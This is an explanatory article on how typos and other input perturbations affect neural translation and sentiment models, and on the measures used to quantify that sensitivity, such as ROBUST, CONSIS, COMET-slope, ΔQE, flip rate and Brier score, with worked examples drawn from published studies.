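# How Sensitive Neural Machine Translation and Sentiment Analysis Models Are to Changes in Their Input, and How This Is Measured

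## What is an input perturbation, and why can one letter change a model's output?

Neural machine translation uses an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training on examples, to translate text from one human language into another. Sentiment analysis sorts text by the attitude it expresses, usually into positive and negative, sometimes into star ratings. Both work on text that people have typed, which can contain typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. An input perturbation is a controlled change to such text. A researcher alters a sentence and compares the model's output for the original, called the clean input, with its output for the altered version. The model's sensitivity is the size of the difference between the two outputs.

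The German translation of "The doctor called last week" is "Der Arzt hat letzte Woche angerufen", and any reader would recognize the restaurant review "The food was great, and we will be back" as positive. A person would give the same translation if "doctor" were misspelled as "doctro", and the same judgment of the review if "great" were misspelled as "graet", but a model's output can change.

### From a sentence to a translation or a label

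The classic neural translation system is an encoder-decoder model. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, describe the version that was standard at the time. The encoder runs over the source sentence in both directions and computes a vector hⱼ for each source token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each vector reflects the token and its surroundings. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At step i it forms a weighted sum

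cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₘhₘ

in which the weight αᵢⱼ estimates how much source token j matters for the next target token. From cᵢ, its own internal state and the token it has just produced, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure named beam search keeps the most probable partial translations, twelve of them in these experiments, and returns the best complete one. The later Transformer design drops the token-by-token reading and relates all tokens to each other at once, but a Transformer encoder-decoder keeps the same division of labour.

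A misspelled source word can therefore affect the output by changing its own vector, the vectors of its neighbours and the weights αᵢⱼ. Because each target token also influences the choice of the next, one wrong word early in the translation can make later words wrong too.

A sentiment classifier condenses the review into a vector, and a final layer turns that vector into one score per label. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. If the positive score is a and the negative score is b, the probability of positive is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Suppose the clean review scores 2.0 for positive and 0 for negative, which gives a 0.88 probability of positive. If "graet" changes the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, the probability falls to 0.43 and the label flips. If the probability had fallen only to 0.55, the label would have stayed positive, and someone checking only the label would have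 missed the large drop.

A general language model doesn't need a separate encoder or a classification layer. Its basic training task is to predict the next token of a text, and the user specifies the task in the prompt. For translation, the prompt can be an instruction to translate into German, followed by the doctor sentence. For sentiment analysis, it can ask whether the review is positive or negative, and the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word then serve as label probabilities. An input perturbation changes the doctor sentence or the review but keeps the instruction the same, because rewording the instruction would be a different experiment.

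Language models now dominate competitive translation. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs yearly contests on common test sets. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports 36 submissions, most of them using language models, usually with further training for the task. Some systems call a model many times per sentence. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model generates a pool of candidate translations by repeated refinement, and language models then vote on pairs of candidates.

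### How one letter changes the tokens

Most of these networks never receive letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary and gives each entry a number, and the number picks out a row in a table of vectors, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*. Early neural translation systems had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words, and anything outside the list was simply unknown. Sennrich and colleagues replaced whole words with subwords, using a method adapted from data compression, byte pair encoding:

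1. Split every word in the training text into characters and add an end-of-word mark.
2. Find the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols and merge it into one new symbol.
3. Repeat for a chosen number of merges (59,500 in one of their English–German vocabularies).
4. To split a new word, start from its characters and apply the learned merges in order.

Their toy example has four training words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges join, in order, r with the end-of-word mark, l with o, "lo" with w, and e with the word-final r. The word "lower" is not in the list, but these merges turn it into two tokens, "low" and a word-final "er". If two letters are swapped to give "lowre", the merges still build "low", but no others apply because r is no longer at the end of the word and e no longer comes before it. The misspelled word therefore becomes four tokens: "low", "r",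 "e" and the end-of-word mark. None of them represents the ending "er".

Real vocabularies behave the same way. Altıntaş and colleagues ran "doctor" and "doctro" through several widely used tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Aya, Tekken | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
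| ByT5 (bytes) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

The table of vectors doesn't link the row for "doctor" to the rows for "doct" and "ro". The network has to learn any link from its training text, where the correct spelling is far more common than this particular error. The pieces can also be misleading. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", a single token that becomes "you" and "neg" when one letter is added ("youneg"). Or a piece may be so rare that training has hardly adjusted its vector, as with "sembly", which *LiteToken* (2026) obtains from "asssembly".

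Translation models probably have an additional source of error in the way they learn to handle rare words. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words in German training data and found 56 compounds and 21 names. It is often right to translate the pieces of a compound one by one and to copy those of a name, but both methods give the wrong output for a misspelling like "doctro".

Models can often still produce the right output despite this fragmentation. Tsuji and colleagues asked language models to name a word from its definition ("a young swan" for "cygnet"), kept only the items that each model solved, and then inserted one random character into the most important token of the definition. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.86 for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and to 0.95 for the larger one with 27 billion. When the team switched off the 0.5% of internal units that responded most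 strongly to typos, the 2-billion model's accuracy fell further on misspelled definitions, to 0.73, and also fell on clean ones, to 0.84. The units that help the model handle typos apparently also help it process correctly spelled text. In *LiteToken*, single-token misspellings reduced the performance of two Qwen-3 models by only 1.78% and 0.98%.

Changing one letter can also cause an error without breaking a word into fragments. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of 14 models that differed only in their tokenizer gave a wrong answer, although both words have their own tokens. The models received a vector learned in training, but for the wrong word. A translation system would have the same problem with "The doctor called last weak".

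Capitalizing a word can also change which vocabulary entry represents it. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), GPT-4's vocabulary contains 11 versions of "apple" that differ in capitals and spacing, and a model has to learn the spelling of each one separately.

### Models that read characters or bytes

A character-level model has one token per character. A byte-level model has one token per byte, the unit in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while "ş" or a Chinese character takes two or more. A byte-level model splits "doctro" into six known tokens with the last two swapped, and no word can be unknown to it.

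A character-level model avoids splitting a misspelled word into unfamiliar subwords, but it must still recognise the word from the altered letters, and it may have learned to rely on exact letter order. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) found that a fully character-level translation system also failed on scrambled words.

The 14 models in *TokSuite* share architecture, training data and starting weights, which makes the tokenizer's effect easier to isolate, although they answered simple multiple-choice questions rather than translating or classifying sentiment. Under noise such as typos and scanning errors, the models lost on average 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the other four languages. The byte-level model lost 14% in English and 18% in the others. It lost only 6% on English misspellings, where the average was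 14%, but 17% on English typing slips, where the average was 15%. With 40 base questions per language, gaps of two or three points are weak evidence of a real difference.

A byte-level model also covers less text with the same number of training tokens. 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer. The most robust of the 14 models used TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with 32,000 entries that limits how many ways the same word can be split, for instance by ignoring capitals. It lost 17% on average over all the perturbations, but it also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions.

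### Kinds of perturbation

The plainest way to sort perturbations is by the level of the text that they change.

| Level | Translation input | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The doctor called last week. | The food was great, and we will be back. |
| Character | The doctro called last week. | The food was graet, and we will be back. |
| Word | The physician called last week. | The meal was great, and we will be back. |
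| Sentence | Last week the doctor called. | We went on a Tuesday. The food was great, and we will be back. |
| Capitals and punctuation | the doctor called last week | The food was GREAT, and we will be back!!! |

Character changes insert, delete, substitute or reorder letters. Some are invisible to readers. For example, a Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" on the screen, but the tokenizer processes it as a different symbol.

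Perturbations also differ in origin. Synthetic noise is generated by a rule. Belinkov and Bisk illustrate four rules with the word "noise". Swapping two neighbouring letters gives "nosie", shuffling everything between the first and last letter gives "nisoe", shuffling all letters gives "iones", and hitting an adjacent key gives "noide". Natural noise consists of errors that people really made. Belinkov and Bisk collected theirs from Wikipedia edit histories and essays by language learners, and built a list of wrong forms for each word. They then replaced every word for which they had an error, between 40% and 51% of the words in their test sets. Hardly anyone writes a text with so many errors, so a result on "natural noise" can describe text that is noisier than what people normally write.

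Researchers can choose a change at random or search for one that makes the model fail. They use random changes to estimate how often a model fails under a given kind of noise, and they search to find out whether a failure exists at all. A change found by searching is called an adversarial example. The search is a white-box attack if it uses the model's internal weights and a black-box attack if it has no access to them. Tsuji and colleagues combined random and targeted choices by adding a randomly chosen letter to the word that mattered most, so their accuracy figures are probably lower than those for a typo in a random place.

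Whether a model's response to an edit counts as a fault depends on how the edit affects meaning. If the edit preserves meaning, the correct output stays the same or means the same. If "The doctor called last week" becomes "The doctor called last month", a system that still writes "letzte Woche" ("last week") in German has failed to react to a change in meaning. A classifier makes the same mistake if it still labels a review positive after "The food was great" becomes "The food was not great". The correct response also depends on the task. Replacing "food" with "pizza" should change the review's German translation but not its sentiment label.

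Spelling can carry meaning. The extra letters in "greaaaat" are deliberate, and a translator might want to keep their effect. The organisers of WMT (2026) considered testing whether a system reproduces stretched letters, internet slang and strings of punctuation when the user requests it. Such spelling would rarely change a sentiment label, though it might change a star rating.

All these perturbations change the text given to a trained model. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) examines a different problem, noise in the training data, such as mismatched sentence pairs.

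### Three scores for translations

The label for the review is easy to check because it is either right or wrong. A sentence can have many correct translations, so researchers rely on automatic scores, which most often compare the model's translation with a human one.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 as a quick substitute for human judges. It measures how many of a translation's word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in a reference translation, and it penalises translations that are too short. A correct synonym does not count as a match, so "Doktor" is a miss if the reference has "Arzt".

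The chrF score (Popović, 2015) compares sequences of characters. It combines the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. A correct word with the wrong ending therefore keeps most of its credit, which helps in languages with many word forms.

COMET is a neural network trained on human quality ratings. It takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and returns a score. It can give a good paraphrase a high score, but it has its own subword tokenizer, so a misspelling in the source perturbs COMET's input as well as the translation model's.

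None of these three scores is the best available any more. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints results from WMT's 2026 comparison of scoring methods with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The chrF score reached 0.746, the 2022 version of COMET 0.736 and a subword variant of BLEU 0.725, while the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash, judging without a reference, reached 0.830. Results were more mixed a year earlier. In the *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), language models ranked whole systems well, but scores that use a reference beat them on individual segments. Developers have begun to switch to language-model judges. *North Small Translate* (Cohere, 2026) uses one because two newer neural scores, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer track human ratings well. Much of the older work on perturbations reports BLEU, which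 can show that a translation has collapsed but is a poor guide to whether a typo made it slightly worse.

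## How is sensitivity turned into a number?

*Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) shows how changing one letter can make a neural system mistranslate a sentence. The Finnish sentence "Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta" means "It certainly seems probable", and the system correctly translated it as "It certainly seems very likely". When "tuntuu" was changed to "tumtuu", the same system produced "It will probably darken quite probably".

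One pair is weak evidence about a system as a whole, so researchers average over thousands of sentences. Before 2020 they usually reported the BLEU score on the perturbed text, which depends on both how well the system translates in general and how much the perturbation hurts it. Niu and colleagues separate the two with a made-up example in which one system scores 40 BLEU on clean input and 38 on perturbed input, while another scores 37 on both. The first system is the better choice for translating only noisy text, but it is also more sensitive, because its score drops by two points while the second system's stays the same.

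### ROBUST and CONSIS

Their first measure is a ratio:

ROBUST = quality on perturbed input / quality on clean input

Quality is the BLEU score against the same human references for both the original and the perturbed text. The first system's ROBUST score is 38/40 = 0.95, and the second's is 37/37 = 1. Subtracting ROBUST from 1 gives the share of quality lost, which is 5% for the first system. Niu and colleagues say the scale runs from 0 to 1, but a system that scores higher on the perturbed text would get a value above 1.

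The second measure, CONSIS, needs no human reference. It compares the system's two outputs with each other. BLEU gives different results depending on which text plays the role of the reference, so Niu and colleagues compute it in both directions and take the harmonic mean. If a is the BLEU of the perturbed output against the clean output and b is the reverse,

CONSIS = 2ab / (a + b)

With a = 60 and b = 70, CONSIS is 64.6.

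A system can have low CONSIS without translating any worse. "Der Arzt hat letzte Woche angerufen" and "Letzte Woche rief der Arzt an" are both correct German for "The doctor called last week", but they share few word sequences. If a typo makes the system switch from the first to the second, CONSIS drops. ROBUST may also drop on that sentence if the reference matches the first version. But over a large test set, such switches should gain matches with the reference about as often as they lose them.

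Niu and colleagues tried both measures on Transformer systems for eight translation directions, to and from English for German, French, Finnish and Japanese. Their first perturbation gave each word (each character in Japanese) a 10% chance of a one-character deletion, insertion or substitution. Their second gave each sentence a 50% chance of appearing all in capitals, all in lower case or with every word capitalised.

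They wanted to know whether the way of splitting words into subwords affects sensitivity. Standard byte pair encoding always splits a word the same way. BPE-Dropout and SentencePiece, as used here, randomise the splits in the training data, so that the network meets the same word in different pieces. The results for misspelled English translated into German were:

| Segmentation | Clean BLEU | Misspelled BLEU | ROBUST | CONSIS |
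|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard byte pair encoding | 39.70 | 29.38 | 74% | 60.6 |
| BPE-Dropout | 39.65 | 33.13 | 84% | 70.7 |
| SentencePiece | 39.85 | 31.87 | 80% | 66.4 |

The three systems perform almost equally on clean text, but their ROBUST scores differ by up to ten points on misspelled text. BPE-Dropout had the highest ROBUST in all 15 tested combinations of translation direction and perturbation. The gaps between systems widened as the share of misspelled words rose from 5% to 20%, so a ROBUST score means little unless the perturbation and its rate are reported with it.

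The systems nearly always ranked in the same order on both measures. Within each language pair, the correlation between the measures was between 0.91 and 0.98, and Niu and colleagues conclude that CONSIS can replace ROBUST when no references exist. The correlation probably overstates how closely the measures agree, because the data points include the same systems at several noise rates, and more noise lowers both measures. CONSIS also can't replace ROBUST for comparisons across languages. Under misspelling, the standard systems for English–German and English–Finnish have almost the same ROBUST (74.0% and 74.4%), but their CONSIS values are 60.6 and 52.8.

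On natural noise, the advantage of randomised segmentation disappeared. Niu and colleagues tested two collections of user-generated text, MTNT (Reddit posts) and 4SQ (restaurant reviews). On French–English MTNT, the standard system and BPE-Dropout both scored 45.84 BLEU. On English–French MTNT, BPE-Dropout scored 33.39 against the standard system's 34.15, and on 4SQ it scored 31.28 against 30.96. Neither system was consistently better after additional training on similar text. The team suggests that the ordinary training data may already contain the common misspellings. The collections also have no clean version of each sentence, so the team could report only BLEU, which ROBUST was meant to improve on and which could hide a small gain in robustness.

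### What a ratio and a comparison of outputs leave out

ROBUST does not measure translation quality. Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to systems with very different amounts of training data. Their English–French system, trained on 23 million sentence pairs, fell from 41.8 to 40.2 BLEU under misspelling, a ROBUST of 0.96. A Kazakh–English system trained on 132,000 pairs fell from 8.0 to 7.8, a ROBUST of 0.97. The second system's ROBUST is slightly higher, but output that scores 8 BLEU is usually close to useless, and a drop of 0.2 BLEU is too small to distinguish from chance.

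In less extreme cases too, a low score on clean text can make a system look more robust than it is. In the Japanese–English experiment of Niu and colleagues, BPE-Dropout and SentencePiece scored almost the same on misspelled text (18.89 and 18.97 BLEU), but BPE-Dropout had the higher ROBUST (85% against 83%) because it had scored lower on clean text. The ratio can therefore mislead readers who don't also see the two scores it is calculated from.

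A more basic problem with CONSIS is that it doesn't measure whether translations are correct. A system that answers every input with "Guten Tag" has a perfect CONSIS, and its ROBUST is 1 as long as its BLEU isn't zero. Real systems don't behave like this, but they can repeat an error. If a system translates "called" as "shouted" with and without the typo, the two outputs match perfectly but are both wrong. A system that writes "letzte Woche" for both "last week" and "last month" also produces matching outputs, but the second is wrong. A high CONSIS is therefore desirable only if the edit preserved the meaning and the translation of the clean input was correct.

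### A slope over many noise levels

ROBUST describes one noise level at a time. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, condense a whole range of levels into one number, which they call COMET-slope. They corrupt between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set, translate each version and record how far the COMET score falls below its value on clean text. They then fit a straight line to the losses. The line has no intercept, because without noise there is no loss. If p is the share of corrupted words at each level and d is the change in COMET points, the usual least-squares formula gives

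slope = (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …) / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The result is the number of COMET points that the system would lose if every word were corrupted, assuming that the line fits. A slope near zero means low sensitivity. Here are invented losses for two systems:

| Share of words corrupted | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4 | −8 |
| 50% | −10 | −15 |
| 75% | −17 | −19 |
| 100% | −24 | −19 |

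For system A, the numerator is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−10) + 0.75 × (−17) + 1 × (−24) = −42.75 and the denominator is 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5625 + 1 = 1.875, so the slope is −22.8. System B has the same slope, although it loses twice as much as system A when a quarter of the words are corrupted.

This happens because the slope is an average of the loss per corrupted word, weighted by p². If the levels run from 10% to 100% in steps of ten, the 100% level gets 26% of the total weight and the 10% level about 0.25%. But users mostly produce light noise. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that people misspelled about 2% of the English words in MTNT. COMET-slope is therefore a stress test, and two systems with equal slopes may handle an occasional typo very differently.

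The straight line also fails at high noise levels. One small English–French model in Peters and Martins's experiments has a clean score of 87.7 and a slope of −71 for swapped letters, which predicts a score below 17 once every word contains a swap. COMET rarely gives scores that low. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to score empty translations, unrelated sentences and unrelated sentences with their words shuffled. The average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.43, or 24 to 43 on Peters and Martins's scale. The true curve for the English–French model almost certainly falls steeply and then flattens out.

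The same floor distorts ratios. In English–German, the empty translations scored 0.335 on COMET and a real system scored 0.837. If a perturbation made that system output nothing, ROBUST would still be 0.40 when computed with COMET, but 0 when computed with BLEU.

### Measures without a reference translation

Reference translations are expensive, and many collections of noisy text have none. Some of these collections include a corrected version of each sentence, so a researcher can translate both versions and use the corrected sentence's translation as the reference. Anastasopoulos (2019) calls the resulting score faux-BLEU in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*. It is the BLEU of the perturbed output against the clean output, which is one of the two directions that CONSIS averages. Peters and Martins add faux-COMET, which uses COMET in the same way and gives more credit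 for paraphrases than faux-BLEU does.

Anastasopoulos applied faux-BLEU to 218,500 English sentences, most of them written by language learners, that annotators had corrected. The translation system was the English–German winner of WMT's 2018 contest. He also counted how often the original and corrected sentences received identical translations, which is the strictest measure of consistency. This happened for 17.6% of sentences overall, and for about 32% of those with one error, 13% with two and 6% with three. For sentences whose translations differed, faux-BLEU fell in almost a straight line, from about 59 with one error to 28 with more than nine. So whether sensitivity grows steadily with noise or jumps at the first error depends partly on the measure.

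He also proposed a noise ratio, which takes into account how much the input changed:

noise ratio = (100 − BLEU between the two outputs) / (100 − BLEU between the two inputs)

The average was 2.55, meaning that the outputs differed about two and a half times as much as the inputs. (The formula is a version, for cases without references, of a success criterion that Michel and colleagues proposed for attacks on translation systems.)

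However, a changed output can be correct. Among sentences with a single error, the output stayed the same for 22% of those with a wrong verb inflection but only 6% of those with a wrong noun. A wrong noun often makes a fluent sentence with a different meaning, and Anastasopoulos points out that a translation system should convey the meaning of the sentence it receives. A faithful translation of the wrong noun still lowers the Faux-BLEU score.

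Peters and Martins's third measure, the quality-estimation difference or ΔQE, asks whether the perturbed output is a worse translation, not whether it is different. It relies on a quality-estimation model, a neural scorer that rates a translation from the source text alone. They use COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET. The formula is

ΔQE = QE(clean source, clean output) − QE(clean source, perturbed output)

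A ΔQE near zero means the two outputs are about equally good. Suppose the correctly spelled input is translated as "Der Arzt hat letzte Woche angerufen", which scores 86. If the misspelled input produces "Letzte Woche rief der Arzt an", which scores 85, ΔQE is only 1, although faux-BLEU would be low. If it instead produces "Der Doctro rief letzte Woche an", with the typo copied, and this scores 71, ΔQE is 15.

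The measures can disagree on real data. Peters and Martins translated 583 German social media posts into English, each in its original and its corrected form. TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, had the lowest faux-BLEU of four systems at 74.6, while OPUS, a small conventional system, had 75.4. ΔQE ranked these two the other way, with TowerInstruct losing 2.2 points and OPUS losing 4.0, probably because TowerInstruct rephrased more but damaged the meaning less. But ΔQE shares one weakness with CONSIS, since two equally bad translations also give a difference of zero.

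### When the scorer itself reacts to noise

In a perturbation experiment, any of the texts that COMET compares can contain noise, so a change in the score may come from COMET itself.

The source is the easiest input to protect from noise. Peters and Martins give COMET and COMETKiwi the clean source even when the translation system received the noisy one. This precaution may matter little for COMET. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took 6,902 good translations and replaced the source of each with an unrelated sentence. The average COMET score fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. When they replaced the reference instead, it fell to 0.45. If a completely wrong source lowers the score by only 0.04, a few typos in the right one should usually lower it by less. Newer scorers are more sensitive to the source. The same replacement lowered the XCOMET-XXL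 score by 0.41. A researcher who switches from COMET to XCOMET and keeps using the noisy source could therefore measure a large loss that has nothing to do with the translations.

Speech translation provides a practical test because the source is audio, so a scorer needs a transcript of it. In *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025) gave COMET and MetricX automatic transcripts with recognition errors. These transcripts worked well as a substitute for the true text. When fewer than 20% of the words were wrong, they were more reliable than a machine translation of the reference back into the source language. Moderate noise in the source therefore need not prevent a useful comparison of systems, though measuring a one-point loss correctly is more demanding.

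Noise in the reference does more damage. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) kept the translations fixed and corrupted their human references. Typos in 30% of the reference lowered the XCOMET-XXL score by 0.214 on average, while adding or removing a negation, which reverses the reference's meaning, lowered it by only 0.073. The comparison isn't quite even, since the negation affects only a word or two, but the typos left the meaning intact. This matters for text collections whose references imitate the original's misspellings, and for faux-COMET when the system copies strange spellings into the output that serves as the reference.

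Finally, the translation itself may contain noise, as when a system copies "Doctro". Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small edits to German–English translations that lowered the scores given by COMET and two other neural scorers, BERTScore and BLEURT. People then rated the same edits. In one case, changing "pot" to "casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by just under 1. The edits lowered the automatic scores significantly more than the human ratings in 25 of 36 combinations of scorer, test year and type of search.

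Character edits had less effect than word edits. They produced a large enough drop in COMET for 10% to 18% of the translations, while deleting words did so for at least half. This is only mildly reassuring for experiments with typos, because the search rejected edits that made a sentence much less probable according to a language model. Misspellings tend to do that, so the search may have rejected many effective ones.

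*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* found that paraphrases and synonyms barely changed COMET's scores for Indian languages, which is some evidence against scorers being oversensitive. Huang and Baldwin's results differ largely because they searched for the worst edits they could find. Scores can be stable on average over ordinary paraphrases even if a search finds bad cases.

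The same experiments, published in 2025, also showed that COMET performed less well on edits that changed a text's structure or meaning.

Scorers can also give a high score to a failed translation. When Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET Ukrainian translations where the task called for Russian, the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. If a perturbation made a multilingual system translate into the wrong language and COMET fell by the same amount, ROBUST would be 0.93, which would look like a mild loss of quality. Zouhar and colleagues recommend checking the output language separately and adding a score based on matching text, such as BLEU or chrF.

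ΔQE may penalize translations for preserving the informal style of user-generated text. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), language models translated social media posts under different instructions, and COMETKiwi mostly gave its worst scores to the outputs from the instructions that preserved the most slang and unusual spelling. A system that translates "niceeee" as "schööön" may have done what the user wanted, but ΔQE would probably count the result as damage, especially because the scorer receives the corrected source, without the extra letters.

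### Accuracy and changed labels

Scoring a classifier's output only requires checking whether each label matches the correct one. The simplest measure of sensitivity is accuracy loss, the accuracy on clean input minus the accuracy on perturbed input. Another measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after perturbation. It can be calculated from the two predictions without knowing the correct labels.

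The loss in accuracy and the flip rate can differ widely. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 reviews into positive and negative, and gets 900 right on clean input and 880 right on perturbed input, a loss of two percentage points. If no prediction goes from wrong to right, only 20 labels have changed, and the flip rate is 2%. At the other extreme, all 100 predictions that were wrong become right and 120 that were right become wrong, so 220 labels have changed and the flip rate is 22%.

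With star ratings, a prediction can also move from one wrong label to another, which accuracy doesn't register at all.

A model's flip rate can be well above its loss in accuracy, and models with the same flip rate can lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two language models each changed about 19.5% of their labels under the same perturbation, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 points for GPT-4.1-Nano.

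The flip rate also depends on the test set. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on French inputs with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. The seven tasks included predicting the star rating of a product review. Changes from right to wrong were concentrated among items where the model's two most probable answers were close in probability before the perturbation. A test set with many borderline reviews will therefore make a classifier look more sensitive.

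The right number depends on how the classifier is used. For a company that only tracks the share of positive reviews, flips in opposite directions may cancel out. If the classifier decides which individual complaints get an answer, each flip matters. Like CONSIS, flip rate doesn't measure whether the output is correct, so a classifier that labels everything positive has a flip rate of zero.

### Accuracy under attack

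Accuracy loss and flip rate usually describe perturbations chosen at random. When researchers search for a change that makes the classifier fail, they report two other figures. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right on clean text and for which the search finds no failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the search does find one. Most searches attempt only the inputs that the classifier gets right to begin with, and then

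accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right, and a search finds a failure for 540 of those 900. The attack success rate is 60%, and accuracy under attack is 36%. If a weaker classifier gets 600 reviews right and has the same attack success rate, its accuracy under attack is 24%. The success rate alone doesn't show which classifier was better, for the same reason that ROBUST doesn't.

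Neither figure estimates how often ordinary typos cause errors. If each random typo in a review has a 5% chance of flipping the label, and the typos' effects are independent, a search that can try 50 different typos has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one flip. The chance rises from 5% to 92% only because the search gets more attempts. The effects of real typos in the same review aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower than 92%. An attack success rate should always be reported with the number of attempts and the kinds of edits allowed.

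It also assumes that the edit left the correct label unchanged. Researchers usually enforce this with automatic limits, such as a cap on how far the meaning may shift, as measured by another neural network. Huang and Baldwin note that when an attack on a translation scorer succeeds, either the scorer is at fault or the limit let through a real change in meaning. The same ambiguity arises when a sentiment classifier's label flips after an attack replaces "great" with "tremendous", or with "big", which is further from the original meaning.

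### Changes in probability

Confidence change is the probability of a given label on perturbed input minus its probability on clean input. In the earlier example, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.55, so the confidence change is −0.33, even though the predicted label stays the same. Both probabilities must be for the same label, because comparing the top label's probability on each input would show no change if a classifier went from 88% sure of "positive" to 88% sure of "negative".

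The Brier score compares the probabilities with the correct answer. For each input, it takes the difference between the probability of each label and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, then squares these differences and adds them up. The final score is the average over all inputs:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − oᵢₖ)²

Here pᵢₖ is the probability that the model gives to label k for input i, and oᵢₖ is the ideal value. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. Some researchers count only one of the two labels in binary tasks, which halves the result. If the model gives a positive review a 0.88 probability of being positive, the score is 0.12² + 0.12² = 0.029. At 0.55 the score is 0.405, and at 0.43 it is 0.650. The fall from 0.88 to 0.55 raises the score more than the fall from 0.55 to 0.43, although only the second flips the label.

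Measures based on labels and measures based on probabilities can rank the same models differently. Yu and colleagues found that at the higher noise level, Qwen3-32B lost 0.68 points of accuracy and the smaller Qwen3-14B lost 1.31. But the larger model's Brier score rose more, by 0.013 compared with 0.009. These differences are small and don't settle which model is less sensitive.

A Brier score also depends on whether the model is generally overconfident. Yu and colleagues corrected for overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities and doesn't change the predicted labels. For Gemma-3-4B on the noisier inputs, this lowered the Brier score from 0.608 to 0.516. The noise had raised it by only 0.011, from 0.597 to 0.608.

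## What did spelling errors do to the first neural translation systems?

In 2017, Belinkov and Bisk tested three translation systems that used the spelling of words in different ways. Nematus, a toolkit behind several of the best entries to the WMT translation competition, splits words into subwords with byte pair encoding. The char2char system reads and writes one character at a time. The charCNN system treats each word as a unit but computes its vector from its letters, using pattern detectors that slide along the word, each covering six letters. Systems that read characters or subwords had done well on word forms missing from their training data, so one might have expected them to cope with misspellings too.

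The test material was TED talks in French, German and Czech, for translation into English. The letter swap changed every word of four or more letters but kept its first and last letters in place. The keyboard error replaced one letter in every word, and the full shuffle scrambled every word. The BLEU scores for German were:

| System | Clean | One swap per word | One wrong key per word | All letters shuffled | Natural errors |
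|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |

The results were similar for the other languages. With one swap per word, Nematus's score fell from 29.65 to 2.94 on Czech, and charCNN's fell from 42.54 to 10.52 on French.

Keyboard errors hurt Nematus's translations even more than swaps did, although a wrong key leaves all the other letters in place. This is probably partly because keyboard errors also changed short words such as "der" and "ist", which the swaps did not. charCNN's lead is hard to interpret because Belinkov and Bisk trained it on TED talks but used ready-made versions of Nematus and char2char. On natural errors, charCNN's ROBUST score is 0.40, slightly below char2char's 0.42.

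All these scores are for text with far more errors than people usually make. At the 2% rate that Peters and Martins cite for English Reddit posts, about two thirds of 20-word sentences would contain no misspelling. Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of changed German words and found substantial losses even at low shares. Misspellings therefore also harm the translation of text that is still readable, but the scores in the table don't measure the effect of an ordinary typo.

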